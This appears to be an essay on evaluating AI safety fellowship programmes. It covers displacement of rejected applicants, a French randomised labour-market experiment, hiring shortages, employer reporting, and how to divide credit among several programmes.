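Suppose AI safety organisations have 30 posts to fill, and a programme admits 10 of 20 equally able applicants by lottery. Without the programme, 5 of those admitted and 5 of those rejected would have got posts, and other candidates would have filled the remaining 20 posts.

| | 10 winners | 10 losers | Other candidates | Posts filled | Gap the lottery finds |
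|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 5 | 5 | 20 | 30 | none |
| Winners take jobs from losers | 7 | 3 | 20 | 30 | 40 points |
| Winners take jobs from other candidates | 7 | 5 | 18 | 30 | 20 points |
| Employers create two more posts | 7 | 5 | 20 | 32 | 20 points |

If winners take jobs from losers, the lottery compares 70% with 30%. Let $w$ and $l$ be the shares of winners and losers in work, and $b$ the share of either group who would have been in work had the programme not run. Then

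$$w - l = (w - b) + (b - l) = 20 + 20 = 40 \text{ points}.$$

Half of the measured effect comes from jobs the winners gained, and half from jobs the losers missed out on. The field employs 30 people, the same number as it would without the programme, yet the programme looks twice as effective as one that adds two people. A result of 20 points is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the field gained two people or none.

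How much a programme harms the job prospects of people who miss out on a place depends on how many others are competing for the same jobs. Poland's technology sector is so large that the women who won a mentor by lottery can hardly have affected the job prospects of those who lost. People on MATS's waitlists compete with its fellows for far fewer jobs.

A candidate who loses a post to a fellow may take another AI safety job that would otherwise have stayed empty. The field then gains a person, even though someone equally good would have filled the fellow's role. Thomas-Walters's second condition is therefore slightly too strict, and an evaluator who wants to measure the total effect on the field has to find out where that candidate went.

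### The French experiment

Researchers can measure displacement directly by comparing whole labour markets with and without a programme. *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) did this with a French scheme for people under 30 who had at least two years of higher education and had struggled to find work for six months or more. Private agencies gave each participant a caseworker, who was meant to see them weekly and help them look for a job.

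The researchers sorted 235 local employment areas into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned areas to offer the scheme to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job seekers, with one area to each share. They then drew lots to decide which individuals got an offer. This let them compare people who lost the draw with similar people in areas that had no scheme.

Eight months later, among people who were unemployed at the start, those offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those in the same areas who lost the draw. But the losers were 2.1 points less likely to have one than job seekers in areas without the scheme, so most of the apparent benefit came from the losers doing worse. By twelve months, the gap between those offered help and the losers had disappeared.

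Fewer than half of those offered help took it up. For every 1,000 who did, Crépon and colleagues estimate that 36 found stable jobs because of the scheme, while 48 of the roughly 2,300 other eligible job seekers nearby failed to find one because of it. An ordinary trial within each area would have given an estimate of 57 jobs gained. The researchers warn against taking the net loss literally, because the figures are also compatible with no net effect.

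The evidence of displacement is suggestive but not conclusive. The 2.1-point loss was significant only at the 10% level, and it did not clearly grow as agencies offered help to more people. It appeared among men but not women, for reasons the researchers could not explain. The experiment may also have missed some displacement, because it did not follow job seekers who were ineligible for the scheme. According to J-PAL's summary, losses were largest where jobs were scarcest, reaching 7.7 points in the most competitive markets. An earlier study of a British scheme for unemployed young people found no significant effect on others, while an earlier Danish study found hints of substantial harm.

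The French scheme mainly helped people search for jobs, whereas a fellowship may make someone a better researcher, which is a gain even if the number of posts is fixed. But the economic model behind the experiment is relevant to AI safety. In that model, employers create enough posts for the extra candidates unless something else is in short supply, such as capital or management, and AI safety organisations say they are short of people who can manage researchers.

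AI safety has too few separate labour markets for anyone to copy this design. In France, only 17% of eligible young people who found a job had to move for it, so each area was nearly a separate market. AI safety researchers often apply for jobs in other cities and countries. An evaluator could treat specialisms such as governance and information security as separate markets, but there are few of them and people move between them. Even with 235 areas, the French researchers struggled to tell whether displacement rose with the share of people offered help.

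### Whether the field is short of people or posts

In April 2026, Weronika Żurek, who works on building the AI safety field, reviewed what organisations had published about their hiring needs. She expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, plus perhaps several hundred from governance fellowships. Some will do more than one fellowship, but the number is still very large for such a small field. She concluded that the field has a strong supply of junior researchers and is short of senior researchers, research managers, experienced operations staff and grantmakers. Żurek was new to AI safety, and much of her evidence came from MATS and from grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. She found almost nothing recent on what policy organisations need.

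The available hiring data fit either a shortage of people or a shortage of posts. One AI safety organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects job. A hiring manager said at least 20 applicants in each round looked ready to advance. Yet some organisations leave posts open for months and would rather have a vacancy than hire the wrong person. These organisations may be too cautious, or many applicants may be less suitable than they look. One organisation found that people with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials.

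One possible explanation is the shortage of supervisors that MATS Research found in its interviews. A senior researcher can supervise only a few junior ones before the work suffers, so organisations hire people who need little supervision, even when they have money for more staff. Some larger organisations had enough supervisors but could not get approval for new posts. Interviewees also expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years, as AI takes over more of the work.

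80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) likewise says that research managers and executives are hard to find. It adds that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, and that most people drawn to the field would rather do research themselves.

Some people think strong researchers are still scarce, however many fellows there are. One critic, who hires for Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, argued that the typical MATS fellow had become weaker as cohorts grew, and that about half of fellows could not really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd disagreed, saying that fellows' technical ability had risen and that many mentors care more about how well someone carries out research than about their grasp of AI safety strategy. MATS's interviewees described research taste, the ability to choose promising questions without constant guidance,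 as perhaps the hardest skill to develop.

The field can therefore have too many junior applicants and too few people who can work independently. If so, a fellow who gets a junior research job has probably displaced someone almost as good. A new research manager who can supervise four people might let an organisation hire five people, including the manager, provided it has the money and did not take the manager from another safety organisation. Today's junior researchers could fill some of the senior posts in a few years, but only if somebody employs them in the meantime.

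### What employers could report

Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if this candidate had not applied. She describes this as close to a one-question survey. Employers could also supply records that don't depend on their opinion.

| Employer's record | Sign that good candidates are scarce | What could mislead |
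|---|---|---|
| Runner-up's score | Far below the hire's | Scores are noisy |
| Time to fill the post | Long, despite a prompt search | The employer's own process is slow |
| Repeated advertisements | The first search found nobody suitable | The employer changed the job or its budget |
| Applicants per hire | Few who meet the standard | Many unsuitable or AI-written applications |

A slow hiring process can look like a shortage of candidates. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Employers should therefore record why each search took as long as it did.

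The runner-up's score is the most useful of these records, but the gap between it and the hire's score tends to exaggerate how much better the hire is, because the top scorer was usually lucky as well as good. If a hire scores 80 on a work test, the runner-up scores 70, and half of the variation in finalists' scores is noise, the expected difference in ability is only 5 points. Hiring managers should also describe the runner-up before they make an offer, since someone they have hired and come to like may seem irreplaceable.

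The answers could greatly change a programme's estimated cost-effectiveness. In the worked example, a $2 million programme brought 20 people into the field, at $100,000 each. Suppose 5 of their posts would otherwise have stayed empty, and runners-up who were 90% as useful would have filled the other 15. If those runners-up found no other work in the field, the gain is

$$5 + 15 \times 0.1 = 6.5 \text{ fellows' worth of work},$$

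and the cost for each of these is about $308,000.

80,000 Hours is the only organisation Thomas-Walters found that comes close to publishing evidence of this kind. It sends employers lists of candidates for particular jobs. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reports 15 cases in 2025 where someone took a role that "otherwise likely wouldn't have been filled". It bases this on the fact that these people had not applied by another route and the employer was not otherwise considering them. That is good evidence that the search got them the job, but the employer might still have hired someone else. A later advertisement, 80,000 Hours' *Headhunting Product Specialist*, puts the number placed since 2025 at more than 40, but doesn't include how many of those roles would have stayed empty. About half of the people hired for roles that 80,000 Hours searched for were never in its database,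 so employers have other ways to find people.

80,000 Hours could test its service by randomising vacancies instead of people. In mid-2025 it said that the number of impactful roles was the main limit on its searches, but it has since had more requests than it can handle. It could draw lots to choose which to take, then compare how quickly and how well employers filled posts with and without its help. By mid-2025 it knew of only 24 placements from 491 searches, so the draw would have to cover many vacancies. The comparison could also miss some displacement, because a candidate who accepts one job is no longer available for another.

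### Screening, faster hiring and new organisations

Several people replied to Thomas-Walters that programmes can help the field without adding a person to it, for example by screening candidates for employers. A fellowship that picks promising people and watches them work for three months saves employers some of that effort, so part of what looks like selection bias in a study of participants may be a service to employers. Thomas-Walters agreed, and proposed asking hiring managers what it would have cost them to find the same person.

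The time saved reading applications is probably a small part of the benefit. Reading 670 applications at five minutes each takes about 56 hours, which is worth little compared with the $50,000 assumed earlier as the cost of a fellowship place. Avoiding a bad hire could be worth much more. MATS Research found that employers learn little from academic references and give most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a recommendation from a colleague they trust. Fellowships provide many of those recommendations.

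However, there may be cheaper ways to screen people. Some of MATS's interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which could assess four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Programmes could also tell employers about strong applicants they had no room for. If employers treat a fellowship as proof of ability, they may choose fellows over equally good people who narrowly missed a place. If places were assigned by lottery, comparing winners with losers would count this advantage as an effect of the programme, although the field gains little from it.

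Programmes can also speed up hiring. If a fellow fills a post after two months when it would otherwise have taken six, the organisation gains four months of work, even if it would eventually have found someone just as good. The field gains less if the fellow would have spent those months in another safety job. Faster hiring is different from measured acceleration in participants' careers, because a fellow can start work sooner by taking a job that someone else would have filled just as soon.

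New organisations are a stronger reply, because their founders create posts. If MATS was essential to Apollo Research, as its co-founder says, then MATS also deserves some credit for the jobs there. But a new organisation needs money and senior staff, and both may come from elsewhere in the field. Suppose it hires ten people, two of them supervisors from an existing organisation. If that organisation cannot replace them and so employs four fewer junior researchers, the field has grown by only four people. Funders would also need to ask whether a shortage of founders is holding the field back, and Żurek found no solid evidence that it is.

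### Several programmes claiming one career

Someone who attends several programmes can appear in the placement figures of each. One fellow's biography on ERA's *Our Fellows* page mentions ARENA, CAMLAB, a summer school on cooperative AI and an AI Safety Camp project. 80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who in 2024 got opportunities they had found on its job board, which also lists courses and fellowships. Someone who found a fellowship there could count as a success for the board and, later, for the fellowship. Adding up every organisation's placements would therefore overstate the number of people in the field.

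Proving that each programme made a difference does not solve this. Suppose someone took a course and a fellowship before entering AI safety, and would have stayed in their old job if they had missed either one. Each programme then has an effect of one career, but the two together also produced only one.

This can mislead a funder even when every evaluation is correct. Suppose the course costs $20,000 per person, the fellowship costs $30,000, and the funder values the career at $45,000. Each programme looks worthwhile if the funder assumes the other will continue. But together they cost $50,000, so a funder who pays for both loses $5,000 on each person.

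When either programme alone would have been enough for the participant to get the job, a funder may make the opposite error and close both, because neither shows an effect when assessed separately.

Impact Academy tries to allow for other influences by estimating its share of the credit. If it thinks a fellow's expected contribution has risen from 2 to 10 and that it was responsible for 10% of the change, it claims 0.8 points. This is more modest than claiming all 8, but nothing ensures that different programmes' shares add up to 100%, so the course might claim 60% of the credit for a career and the fellowship 70%.

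The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit so that the shares do add up. It imagines the programmes arriving in every possible order and averages what each one adds. When the person needs both programmes, whichever arrives second adds the whole career, so each gets

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Each programme also gets half when either alone would have been enough, because whichever comes first then adds the whole career. Funders can use these shares to add up results across the field without counting anyone twice. To decide whether to close one programme, however, a funder needs to know what would happen if only that programme closed. The shares don't show this, because they are the same whether closing it would lose the whole career (if the person needs both) or nothing (if either is enough).

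To estimate these effects, programmes would have to link their records and compare similar people who attended both a course and a fellowship, only one, or neither. Selection bias would be a problem too, because fellowships choose the most promising people from the courses. A course and a fellowship could avoid it if each filled some places by lottery from the same applicants, so that chance decided who got both, one or neither.
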